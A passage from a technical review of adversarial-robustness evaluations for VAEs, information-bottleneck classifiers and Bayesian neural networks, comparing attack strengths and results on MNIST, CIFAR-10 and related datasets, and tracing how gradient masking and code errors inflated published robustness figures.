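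Cemgil and colleagues took a more direct approach, first demonstrating the problem with a small VAE that had a finite list of possible inputs. The training objective weights each input by how often it appears in the data, so an input that never appears has zero weight, and the encoder's response to it keeps its random initial value. A neural network is more constrained because it shares parameters between inputs, but the objective still leaves its behaviour between training images largely unspecified.

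Their repair, the smooth encoder, fills some of those gaps. For each training image, PGD searches within a given radius for the altered image whose code distribution is furthest from the original's. The loss then penalises the distance between the two distributions, measured by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The search needs no labels, and the altered images affect only the encoder.

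To test the result, Cemgil and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its mean codes, and attacked the combination with 100 steps of PGD and ten restarts. These are some of their results on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of faces, at a radius of 0.1:

| Classification task | VAE, clean | VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder, clean | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
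| Gender | 81.1% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.7% |
| Smiling | 82.7% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Necktie | 93.2% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 51.7% |
| Bald | 97.8% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 86.5% |

The ordinary VAE had 0.0 per cent accuracy under attack on all 17 tasks. The smooth encoder did much better on some of them, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its best results may overstate its robustness, because few people in the photographs are bald and a classifier can do well on the baldness task by nearly always answering no. The smooth encoder had almost no resistance to attack on smiling and gender, which divide the photographs more evenly.

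This repair addresses worst-case changes by searching for them during training. When Cemgil and colleagues chose the altered images at random instead, they saw only limited gains. The method is close to adversarial training without labels, and its robustness comes more from the search than from compression. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) similarly describes the smooth encoder as training on the worst transformation of each data point. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) adds a comparable worst-case term to the VAE objective and keeps the compression penalty small, because a larger one might make the representation less expressive.

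### Zero slope at a point

The BNN theorems concern the slope of the average prediction, so they at least involve distance in the input. But the slope only describes how the prediction changes very close to an input, and an attacker can choose any point in the permitted region.

Recall the example in which every training input has x₂ = 0 and the correct score is x₁, with a positive score meaning class A. This time, let the networks in the posterior have the form

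f(x) = x₁ − 100x₂² + w·x₂

where w averages zero. All of them are exactly right on the data. The average score is x₁ − 100x₂², and its slope along x₂ is −200x₂, which is zero at the input (1, 0). FGSM therefore has no reason to change x₂. Yet at (1, 0.2) the average score is 1 − 4 = −3, so a change of 0.2 produces the wrong label.

PGD with a random start easily finds the perturbation. At x₂ = 0.01, the slope is −2, so the attack increases x₂, and the slope gets steeper with every step. Although the cancellation is perfect, it protects only against an attack that computes the gradient exactly at the original input.

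A bound on the worst-case change in the score also requires a limit on curvature, which neither the 2020 theorem nor the later one provides. If the slope in some direction is zero at the original input and the curvature along that direction never exceeds C, a perturbation of size ε in that direction changes the score by at most ½Cε². Here C is 200, so a perturbation of 0.2 can change the score by 4, which is the fall from 1 to −3. C would have to be below 50 for this bound to keep the score positive.

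An attack without gradients can fail for the same reason. Bortolussi and colleagues tested their BNNs with ZOO, which estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at nearby inputs. In the example, the average score is the same at (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), so the estimated slope is again zero. ZOO's poor results against BNNs are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than poor results from an attack that searches further away would be.

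### The assumptions behind the cancellation

The theorems require the exact posterior, because approximations need not give opposite slopes equal weight. Carbone and colleagues reply that the posterior is probably not the only distribution whose gradients cancel, so an approximation that takes less computation may still offer good protection. Even with the exact posterior, a real BNN averages a limited number of samples. Suppose the data leave 700 pixel weights in a linear model undetermined, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can shift the score of a single sampled model by about 5.6. Averaging 50 samples reduces the shift about sevenfold, to about 0.8, but the small slopes that remain in the 700 directions can still together change a label. The attacker can achieve this full shift if the model reuses the same 50 samples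 for every prediction.

Cancellation also requires infinitely wide networks. In the artificial experiment by Bortolussi and colleagues, the steepest average slope away from the data was 0.036 for an HMC network with 512 hidden units, compared with 0.249 for an ordinary network of the same size. Finite networks can therefore come fairly close to cancellation, at least in two dimensions, although the average size of the slope rose slightly between 16 and 64 units before falling at 512. A wide network's outputs can also be very close to those of a Gaussian process while its slopes are quite different, just as 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001 but has a slope of up to 1. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

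The data must also lie on a flat subspace. On a curved surface, the line from an image to a training image is not exactly at right angles to the direction of attack. On a circle of radius 1, a training point 0.1 away is displaced by only 0.005 along the direction of attack, so nearby points almost preserve the cancellation. A point at a distance of 1 is displaced by 0.5. The defenders' argument that curvature does little harm therefore requires the influential training images to be close to the attacked image, which is demanding when each image has hundreds of pixels.

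The theorem covers only inputs on the data manifold, and a random start moves PGD off the manifold immediately. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the slope for the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The slope was zero along the data line, as the theorem requires, but not elsewhere, and the assumed noise level strongly affected its steepness.

Defenders can fairly object that a sensible posterior would not produce a term as extreme as −100x₂². In the simplest cases, averaging gives more stability than the theorem guarantees. If the data lie on a linear subspace and the kernel depends only on dot products, moving an input any distance perpendicular to the subspace leaves the average prediction unchanged. With the common, distance-based squared-exponential kernel, such a move shrinks the average score towards zero but never changes its sign. If the kernel's length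 scale is 1, a move of 0.2 reduces the score by only 2 per cent. An attacker in these cases has to move the input along the subspace, where the data do constrain the model. The kernel of a wide, fully connected network does not guarantee this stability, because it also depends on the input's length, which grows as the input leaves the subspace.

It is less clear that the stability comes from averaging. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* analyses Bayesian linear regression with data on a subspace. If the prior is centred on zero, moving an input at right angles to the subspace leaves the average prediction unchanged and increases only the uncertainty. But a single model at the posterior's peak is just as stable, because it makes the same predictions as the average. The stability comes from the prior, which sets the unused weights to zero, and ordinary training can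 imitate this by penalising large weights. Averaging adds no stability in Gaussian process regression either, because the average prediction is also the single most probable function. In a deep network the average and the peak can differ, and the theorems do not establish which of them changes less under the worst permitted perturbation.

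## Information bottleneck models under stronger attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2021, Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB and CEB against stronger attacks than the original experiments had used. The group included Alexander Alemi, who was lead author on the first VIB paper and co-wrote the claim that CEB could beat adversarial training. The researchers trained new models instead of attacking the old ones, using ten random seeds for each setting, and compared the results with undefended networks of the same structure.

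### MNIST: gains that vanish with restarts

The MNIST experiments used the original VIB design and began with the original attack, FGSM, at radii of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. On the same pixel scale, Alemi's team had tested radii only up to 0.25. The main result held up, as VIB models had much higher accuracy under FGSM than undefended networks, with clean accuracy between 98.2 and 98.9 per cent. However, the most robust models now had β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, and switching off the noise at prediction time changed the results, which it had not done before.

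The results at radius 0.5 first showed that FGSM was missing adversarial examples. At that radius an attacker can reduce any model to chance accuracy, which is 10%, but some VIB models scored higher under FGSM.

Korshunova and colleagues then attacked the models with β = 0.01 using PGD at radius 0.2, with 40 steps of size 0.01. Accuracy fell as they added restarts, eventually reaching zero.

Suppose a single PGD run fools a model on 30 per cent of images. If the other 70 per cent have no adversarial examples within the radius, further runs won't lower its accuracy. But if every image has adversarial examples and each run has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding one, ten runs leave only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, of images correctly classified. The VIB models behaved like the second case, while the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was much closer to the first,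 losing less than three percentage points of accuracy over 20 runs at the larger radius of 0.3.

At radius 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB models less accurate than the undefended network. Qian, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, found the same reversal with convolutional networks, using the same PGD step size and number of steps. At radius 0.1, their ordinary VIB model kept 43.3 per cent accuracy and their undefended network 87.4 per cent. At 0.2, the figures were 0.03 per cent and 22.9 per cent. Under FGSM at 0.2, the VIB model had been more accurate than the undefended network, at 94.2 per cent against 88.7 per cent. Compression may therefore have made these MNIST networks easier to fool.

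### CIFAR-10: a small gain in some seeds

For CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues put an 18-layer residual network in front of the encoder and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. They excluded runs that fell to chance accuracy, mostly those with the strongest compression. The remaining models had over 90 per cent accuracy on clean images.

They first ran PGD once per image, with the 20 steps that Mądry and colleagues had used. Some of the undefended networks scored above 45.8 per cent, the figure for Mądry's adversarially trained network. An undefended network should have almost no robust accuracy at radius 8/255, so a CEB model could also pass 45.8 per cent in this test without being robust. Fischer and Alemi had used a similar 20-step attack for their comparison with adversarial training. The undefended networks were trained without regularisation and overfitted badly, which probably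 made their predictions so confident that their gradients were of little use to PGD.

Korshunova and colleagues also reported in a conference poster that more restarts lowered the scores of the CEB models too. They then combined three stronger attacks. Two used AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, each with a different loss function, 100 steps and five restarts. The third was MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong labels, with 200 steps and ten restarts. The combined attack reduced every undefended network to zero accuracy. The CEB models varied widely from seed to seed, and the best one, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8 per cent accuracy.

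The researchers plotted this model's loss around images of a truck, an aeroplane, a frog and a deer, moving each image towards the worst example PGD had found and in a random direction. The surfaces had large flat areas, unlike the smooth slopes typical of adversarially trained networks. The plots also suggested that the model might resist changes much smaller than 8/255.

Korshunova and colleagues concluded that information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence, and that gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results. They called their experiments "inconclusive" on whether bottlenecks are better than no defence at all.

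The variation between seeds has two possible explanations. Bottleneck models are hard to train, and a lucky starting point may lead to a solution in which compression moves the decision boundary away from the images. If so, the gain is small but genuine, and a more reliable training method might reproduce it. The other possibility is that the attack worked less well on some seeds. The combination of attacks left out Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients and so might do better on a flat loss surface. The figure of 15.8 per cent is also the highest from many trained models, and picking the highest score favours models on which the attack happened to fail. Testing the high-scoring models with Square Attack, and with adversarial examples made on the low-scoring models, would help to separate the two explanations.

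Even if all of the 15.8 per cent is real, it is about a third of the 44.0 per cent that Mądry's network kept under the full AutoAttack. The re-evaluation did not include Fischer and Alemi's own CEB networks, which had a different architecture and did best without batch normalisation, so its results may not apply to them. However, those networks still lack a reliable test, since the attack that made them look good also made undefended networks look good.

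### Later models tested without PGD or AutoAttack

Several later papers propose bottleneck models trained without adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, Zhai and Zhang (2021) attributed VIB's weakness to its random noise and removed the noise. A second network estimates the mutual information between image and code by learning to tell matching pairs from shuffled ones, and the encoder is trained to make that estimate small. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between the two networks.

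On MNIST at radius 0.1, their model kept 72.1 per cent accuracy under FGSM, against 16.4 per cent for VIB and 7.9 per cent for an ordinary network. Dropout alone reached 36.1 per cent, so VIB did worse than dropout in these experiments, although it had done better in Alemi's. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.05, dropout also beat their model, by 46.5 to 41.8 per cent.

Zhai and Zhang also tested DeepFool and a targeted version of FGSM. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. It needed an average change of 2.20 to fool their MNIST model and 1.13 to fool the ordinary one. But DeepFool uses gradients at every step, so masked gradients could also make the distance look larger than it is. Zhai and Zhang warn that resistance to the two FGSM attacks may not carry over to other attacks. They did not run PGD or AutoAttack.

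Their results may be most useful for choosing β. As they increased β from zero, accuracy under FGSM rose while clean accuracy barely changed, until the code started to lose information about the label. Beyond that point, both accuracies fell. Whether the same β would be best against a stronger attack is unknown.

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, used ImageNet photographs and film reviews, so their results are not direct evidence about MNIST or CIFAR-10. They added a term to the VIB loss that discourages overconfident predictions. With β = 0.01, this raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 72.8 to 75.0 per cent, but FGSM at radius 0.1 succeeded 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent against VIB and 68.9 per cent against the original network.

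Increasing the radius to 0.5 lowered FGSM's success rate against the original network to 67.7 per cent. A good attack should never do worse with a larger radius, so FGSM was evidently overshooting. This makes it a poor basis for comparing the models. Weingarten and colleagues also ran the stronger, targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. At β = 0.01, fooling their model took an average l2 change about twice as large as fooling the original network did, and fooling VIB took one about four times as large as the original network's. But this attack also uses gradients, so gradient masking could have inflated the distances.

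The film reviews provide better evidence. Weingarten and colleagues used two attacks that change words or letters based on the model's outputs, not its gradients. One of them succeeded every time against the original language model but only 28.4 per cent of the time against the best bottleneck version. Gradient masking cannot explain that gap, but noise might, because the bottleneck model made a fresh random draw for each prediction, which can mislead an attack that compares outputs. The test also used only 200 reviews. With the strongest compression, at β = 0.1, the same attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, so compressing more did not necessarily make the model more robust.

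The 2025 papers leave the same gap. The group's follow-up, *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, again omits PGD and AutoAttack, and *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* uses only a single-step gradient attack. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* cites the robustness its method inherits from VIB, but VIB has little robustness on MNIST at radius 0.2.

### Attacks made on a different network

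The bottleneck's position in the network might also matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) studied systems in which a device compresses an image and sends the result to a server, which finishes the classification. A small device can only run a few layers, so it needs a shallow bottleneck, near the input. The study compared shallow bottlenecks with deep ones, placed just before the final layer, and with ordinary networks.

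On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary 18-layer network by 87.0 percentage points, but lowered that of the version with a deep bottleneck by only 6.8 points. FGSM lowered accuracy by 74.6 points for the ordinary network and 39.5 for the bottleneck version. Oddly, FGSM is the cruder attack, yet it did far more damage to the bottleneck model than Carlini–Wagner did.

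A possible explanation comes from a related TU Wien thesis, *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks* (Szabó, 2024). Szabó made the FGSM and Carlini–Wagner images using only the ordinary networks, then tested the bottleneck models on them, to simulate an attacker who does not know about the bottleneck. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes the smallest change that fools one network, so its images may easily fail to fool another. FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius, so its images tend to transfer better. Szabó also co-wrote the paper, and several of the paper's CIFAR-10 figures match those in the thesis almost exactly, although the paper does not make clear which network the attacks used.

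These experiments therefore measure how well adversarial examples transfer, which is a much easier test than a white-box attack. Their results on bottleneck depth are also inconsistent. Furutanpey and colleagues found the deep bottleneck more robust on CIFAR-10, but in Szabó's MNIST tests, FGSM lowered the accuracy of the deep version of the 18-layer network by 13.3 points and that of the shallow version by 5.5. A white-box attack would have to be adapted somewhat for these models because they round their codes to discrete values, and rounding has zero slope almost everywhere.

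Both works include one attack aimed at the bottleneck itself, which alters an MNIST digit until its code resembles that of a "1". This attack reduced the accuracy of the 18-layer network with a deep bottleneck from about 97 per cent on clean images to 52.3 per cent. The transferred Carlini–Wagner images had reduced the same model's accuracy by less than ten percentage points. The attacks did not have equal budgets, and some of the digits are visibly altered, but the result shows that testing a bottleneck only with attacks that do not target it can be misleading.

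### Later models tested with PGD or AutoAttack

Qian and colleagues tried to make VIB more robust by using a reference network, an ordinary classifier trained beforehand on clean images. The bottleneck model learns to reproduce the reference network's numerical outputs instead of the labels, which don't show how much one digit resembles another. On MNIST at radius 0.2, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0.03 to 17.5 per cent, still below the undefended network's 22.9. A network without a bottleneck, trained on the same reference outputs, scored 15.1 per cent. Compression therefore seems to contribute little to the improvement over plain VIB.

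Their CIFAR-10 results look better. The model with a reference network had 62.6 per cent accuracy at radius 0.03, but the undefended network kept 46.4 per cent under the same attack. Masked gradients are a more likely explanation for the undefended network's high accuracy than too few attack steps, because the attack took 40 steps of 0.007, enough to move a pixel more than nine times the radius. Masked gradients could have inflated both scores.

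Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) knew of the re-evaluation by Korshunova and colleagues and tested their model more thoroughly in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Their method, CausalIB, is based on the idea that VIB's code mixes the content of an image with its style, such as background and colour. It adds random noise to the code several times and measures how much the output changes per unit of noise. The loss penalises differences between these measurements, which is meant to separate the effects of content and style.

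CausalIB kept 28.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, compared with 18.6 per cent for VIB and zero for an undefended network. On MNIST, Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only at 8/255, about a tenth of the usual radius, where the undefended network kept 56.0 per cent. At a radius of about 0.2 they used 20 steps of PGD, which left CausalIB with 53.7 per cent and VIB with 41.8 per cent. Korshunova and colleagues reduced VIB's accuracy to zero at that radius, and Qian and colleagues reduced it to 0.03 per cent, so CausalIB's MNIST score would probably also fall under a stronger attack.

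Hua and colleagues offer several checks as evidence against gradient masking. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy on MNIST fell to chance or below as the radius grew. They also report that black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones. For CausalIB on CIFAR-10, however, accuracy under PGD was 36.0 per cent in the black-box test and 35.9 in the white-box test, a difference well within the margin of error. Full access to a model should give the attacker a clear advantage, as it did against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. For plain VIB, black-box FGSM did more damage than white-box FGSM, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

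The noise is another concern, because an attack that does not average gradients over repeated draws of the noise can overestimate robustness by many points. Hua and colleagues do not mention such averaging for their AutoAttack test, and CausalIB leads VIB by only ten points.

The table lists the main tests. A dash marks a setting the paper does not specify, and results are accuracies under attack unless marked otherwise.

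| Model | Dataset | Radius | Attack | Restarts | Sampling in the attack | AutoAttack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB, Korshunova and colleagues | MNIST | 0.2 | PGD, 40 steps | Increased until accuracy reached zero | 12 draws per prediction, or none | No | 0% |
| CEB, best seed, Korshunova and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted | 5, 5 and 10 | – | In part | 15.8%; undefended 0% |
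| Adversarial information bottleneck, Zhai and Zhang | MNIST | 0.1 | FGSM | None | None, no noise | No | 72.1%; undefended 7.9% |
| Adversarial information bottleneck, Zhai and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | FGSM | None | None, no noise | No | 41.8%; undefended 25.1% |
| Tighter bound, Weingarten and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.1 | FGSM | None | One draw per prediction | No | Attack succeeds 57.6% of the time; undefended 68.9% |
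| Deep bottleneck, Szabó | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | FGSM, transferred | None | None, made on ordinary network | No | Loses 39.5 points; undefended 74.6 |
| Deep bottleneck, Furutanpey and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No fixed limit | Carlini–Wagner | – | – | No | Loses 6.8 points; undefended 87.0 |
| VIB with reference, Qian and colleagues | MNIST | 0.2 | PGD, 40 steps | Random start, number – | – | No | 17.5%; undefended 22.9% |
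| VIB with reference, Qian and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | PGD, 40 steps | Random start, number – | – | No | 62.6%; undefended 46.4% |
| CausalIB, Hua and colleagues | MNIST | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Preset | – | Yes | 95.1%; undefended 56.0% |
| CausalIB, Hua and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Preset | – | Yes | 28.7%; undefended 0% |

None of the later models in the table has met all the checks for a noisy or compressed classifier. CausalIB has met the most, and its CIFAR-10 score is the best evidence that a bottleneck trained without adversarial examples can provide some robustness. Hua and colleagues cite the Carlini–Wagner method, a general-purpose attack from 2017, as their adaptive attack. The next test should average AutoAttack's gradients over many draws of the code and add an attack designed around CausalIB's noise. The papers that introduced the adversarial information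 bottleneck and the tighter bound did not test them against PGD or AutoAttack.

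## Bayesian neural networks under stronger attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Matthew Wicker and Luca Laurenti had argued that BNNs were robust and had worked with Carbone on the 2020 theorem. Later that year, they joined Matthew Yuan in an early attempt to break BNNs with something other than FGSM and PGD. They looked for attacks that don't depend on the gradient, reasoning that if averaging makes the gradient uninformative, an attacker should stop relying on it.

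### Searching without the gradient

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) adapts three existing attacks to BNNs. One, ZOO, estimates the gradient from the BNN's average predictions. Another trains an ordinary network, called a surrogate, to copy these predictions. It then runs a gradient attack on the surrogate and tries the resulting images on the BNN.

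The third is a genetic algorithm. It starts with random changes within the permitted radius and scores each one by querying the BNN's average prediction and measuring the loss. It then draws random pairs, keeps the better member of each pair, combines the winners into new candidates, alters some of those at random, and repeats for a fixed number of generations.

The tests compared five ways of approximating the posterior, on MNIST at radius 0.1 and Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.05. HMC was the most exact, and SWAG was the closest to ordinary training. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that ordinary training visits near its end. Under PGD on MNIST, the HMC networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy and the SWAG networks about 10 per cent.

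The genetic attack was much more effective than PGD against HMC. Across the tests, Yuan and colleagues found adversarial examples for up to 40 per cent of the images that the BNN still classified correctly under gradient attacks. If a network had 95 per cent accuracy under PGD, misclassifying 40 per cent of those remaining images would reduce its accuracy to about 57 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic attack improved on PGD by up to 30 per cent against HMC, but PGD remained the best attack on the other approximations.

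The surrogate attack also beat PGD on the MNIST HMC networks, although it searches for perturbations without querying the BNN. This is strong evidence that the HMC networks were masking their gradients.

PGD was also at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the posterior. It ran for only five steps with one restart, because every step had to average over many sampled networks. It also used the average of the networks' loss gradients, whereas the genetic attack scored candidates by the average prediction. Some of the genetic attack's advantage may therefore have come from using the right objective.

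Even under the genetic attack, the HMC networks kept considerably higher accuracy than researchers usually report for ordinary networks. But Yuan and colleagues took the figures for ordinary networks from earlier work and did not run the genetic attack on such networks. The attack is also inefficient on images. For a linear model with 784 weights of equal size, a change drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range typically moves the score about 1/48 as far as the worst change does. Selection and recombination improve on that starting point, but the search can still easily miss adversarial examples. The measured accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the HMC networks' accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and probably loose ones.

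Bortolussi and colleagues, whose team again included Wicker and Laurenti, revisited the question using only ZOO. Among their most accurate MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, ZOO did the least damage to those trained with HMC, more to those trained with variational inference and the most to ordinary ones. They chose ZOO because it had worked against networks with obscured gradients. But against Yuan and colleagues' HMC networks on MNIST, ZOO had done no better than PGD, while the genetic and surrogate attacks had done much better.

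The comparison is harder to interpret because Bortolussi and colleagues measured how far the attack moved the predicted probabilities rather than how often it changed the label. They also reused the attack strengths from an earlier experiment, where they had set a different strength for each training method based on its average robustness. The plots therefore don't compare the three kinds of network at the same radius.

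Their gradient attacks did use a common radius. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.05, PGD lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 63.9 per cent for the HMC network, from 86.2 to 58.1 per cent for the variational network and from 89.1 to 41.0 per cent for the ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar figures. Both attacks used expected loss gradients, estimated from 50 posterior samples, so the BNNs again faced the weaker form of attack. An ordinary network has only one set of weights, so averaging does not change an attack on it, and this flaw can only have made the BNNs look more robust by comparison.

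The first negative result came from outside this group, in Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *On the adversarial robustness of Bayesian machine learning models*. Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and, according to Feng and colleagues, observed no difference in robustness.

### Errors in the published code

Feng and colleagues then set out to explain why the published results disagreed. They found four papers that claimed robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not already been refuted, and examined all of them. They could not check two other papers, both from 2021, which reported gains for larger convolutional networks, because neither team had released its code.

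The oldest of the four, by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal in 2018, used Monte Carlo dropout in a 50-layer network that told cats from dogs. Smith and Gal wanted to know whether uncertainty could reveal adversarial images, and compared clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise. Feng and colleagues found three errors:

- The code left the normalisation layers in training mode, so each image's result depended on the rest of its batch. Because the three kinds of image went through the network separately, differences between batches could help to tell them apart.
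- The pixels of the noisy images ran from 0 to 255, but the code cut every value off at 0 and 1. This destroyed most of the detail and made the noisy images nearly identical.
- The attack applied the softmax function twice.

When Feng and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on the BNN's average prediction, the gradients shrank along the way, so they switched dropout off and attacked the resulting deterministic network. Starting from the images this produced, they ran another 40 steps against the BNN's uncertainty, averaging over ten samples at each step. The combined attack lowered the BNN's accuracy to 2 per cent at a radius of 10/255, on a task where guessing would score 50. The images from the deterministic network were a good enough starting point for the second stage, even though the first stage did not target the average prediction.

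The attack in the code for the two papers by Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues averaged loss gradients and applied softmax twice, and numerical overflow made the gradients zero for many images. In the fourth paper, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that was meant to make BNNs more robust. Their code attacked one randomly chosen network at a time with a very large step size. Feng and colleagues instead averaged 20 sampled predictions and set the step size to a tenth of the radius.

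The table compares MNIST accuracies before and after the corrections. Feng and colleagues themselves ran both versions of the attack on the model by Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Version of the attack | Radius | PGD steps | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, Carbone and colleagues | As published | 0.1 | 15 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC, Carbone and colleagues | Corrected | 0.3 | 40 | 11.6% | 2.2% |
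| Variational inference, Carbone and colleagues | As published | 0.1 | 15 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference, Carbone and colleagues | Corrected | 0.3 | 40 | 51.5% | 0.07% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original settings | 0.16 | 15 | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Corrected | 0.16 | 15 | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original settings | 0.3 | 15 | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Corrected | 0.3 | 15 | 8.6% | 0.04% |

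(One label in the published results gives the corrected radius for the model by Zhang and colleagues as 0.10, but the appendix gives it as 0.16.)

The fall from 97.0 to 2.2 per cent is the audit's most striking result, but the two figures come from different tests. Carbone and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.1 and used 15 PGD steps. For the corrected runs, the appendix by Feng and colleagues gives 40 steps and a radius of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST. The drop therefore combines the effects of better code, a longer search and a larger permitted change, and the published figures don't separate them. They show that these networks have almost no robustness at the standard radius, but not how much the same networks would keep at 0.1.

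The results for the model by Zhang and colleagues show the effect of the coding errors more clearly, because the radius stayed the same. At a radius of 0.3, correcting the errors cut accuracy under FGSM by about two thirds. Accuracy under PGD could fall little further, because the faulty attack had already reduced it to 3.6 per cent.

Results on Fashion-MNIST can be compared at the original radius, though the networks differ. Carbone and colleagues reported that under PGD at radius 0.1, their HMC network kept 82.6 per cent accuracy and their variational network 91.6 per cent. When Feng and colleagues trained their own networks and attacked them at the same radius, HMC kept 6.7 per cent and variational inference 5.5 per cent. Different architectures could explain part of these gaps, but are unlikely to explain all of them, since both exceed 70 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also found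 the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for a 2021 paper led by Wicker. That paper reported a robust accuracy of 40 per cent for HMC in this setting, which they put at around 6 per cent without those errors.

The corrected FGSM results also count against the idea that cancelling gradients protects a BNN. HMC approximates the posterior better than variational inference does, so an HMC network's gradients should cancel more completely and FGSM should do less damage. Instead, FGSM left the HMC network with 11.6 per cent accuracy and the variational network with 51.5 per cent. The two networks may differ in other ways, but Carbone and colleagues had reported the opposite order.

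None of this contradicts the theorems, which Feng and colleagues do not dispute. The paper by Bortolussi and colleagues dates from 2025 but circulated as a preprint from 2022, so its experiments may predate the criticism. Its lower figures for MNIST at radius 0.1 still suggest a large advantage for HMC over ordinary training. Running PGD against the average prediction of the same networks at the same radius would show how much of that advantage is real.

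### New networks, attacked through the average prediction

Feng and colleagues trained new BNNs because faulty attacks on old models don't prove that better BNNs would also fail. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, and trained ordinary networks for comparison. The architectures were a small four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, with HMC run only on the small network.

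The attacker had full access to the model and could draw samples from its posterior. At each of 40 PGD steps, the attacker drew ten networks, averaged their predictions and followed the gradient of the loss on that average. Feng and colleagues then measured accuracy with an average over 100 networks. The table gives their results for the small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before the attacks, every model scored above 99 per cent on MNIST, between 92 and 94 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, and between 93 and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10.

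| Method | MNIST, 0.3, FGSM | MNIST, 0.3, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1, PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255, FGSM | CIFAR-10, 8/255, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
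| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under PGD, every network's accuracy was below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than all four kinds of BNN. On CIFAR-10, the BNNs' accuracies ranged from 4.2 to 5.3 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the ordinary network, and the results for mean-field variational inference varied by more than two points between runs. Feng and colleagues concluded that there was no significant difference.

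Testing only with FGSM, a weaker attack, could have led to the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods beat the ordinary network under FGSM, and function-space variational inference kept 43.9 per cent accuracy, almost 20 points more than the ordinary network. The whole advantage disappeared under 40 steps of PGD. FGSM did not favour BNNs consistently either, since on MNIST the mean-field network did far worse than the ordinary one.

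Attacks built on ten networks at a time could fool the averaged prediction of 100. If the sampled networks had opposite weaknesses, as in the two-coordinate example, PGD on the average would have had little effect. Its success suggests that the networks share many of their weaknesses, as one would expect if they had all learned to rely on the same fragile features.

Feng and colleagues did not run AutoAttack because PGD had already broken every model. They did not try to reduce accuracy to zero, though they believe a better-tuned attack could. The few per cent of accuracy left in the table is therefore not evidence of partial robustness, especially as the ordinary networks keep about as much.

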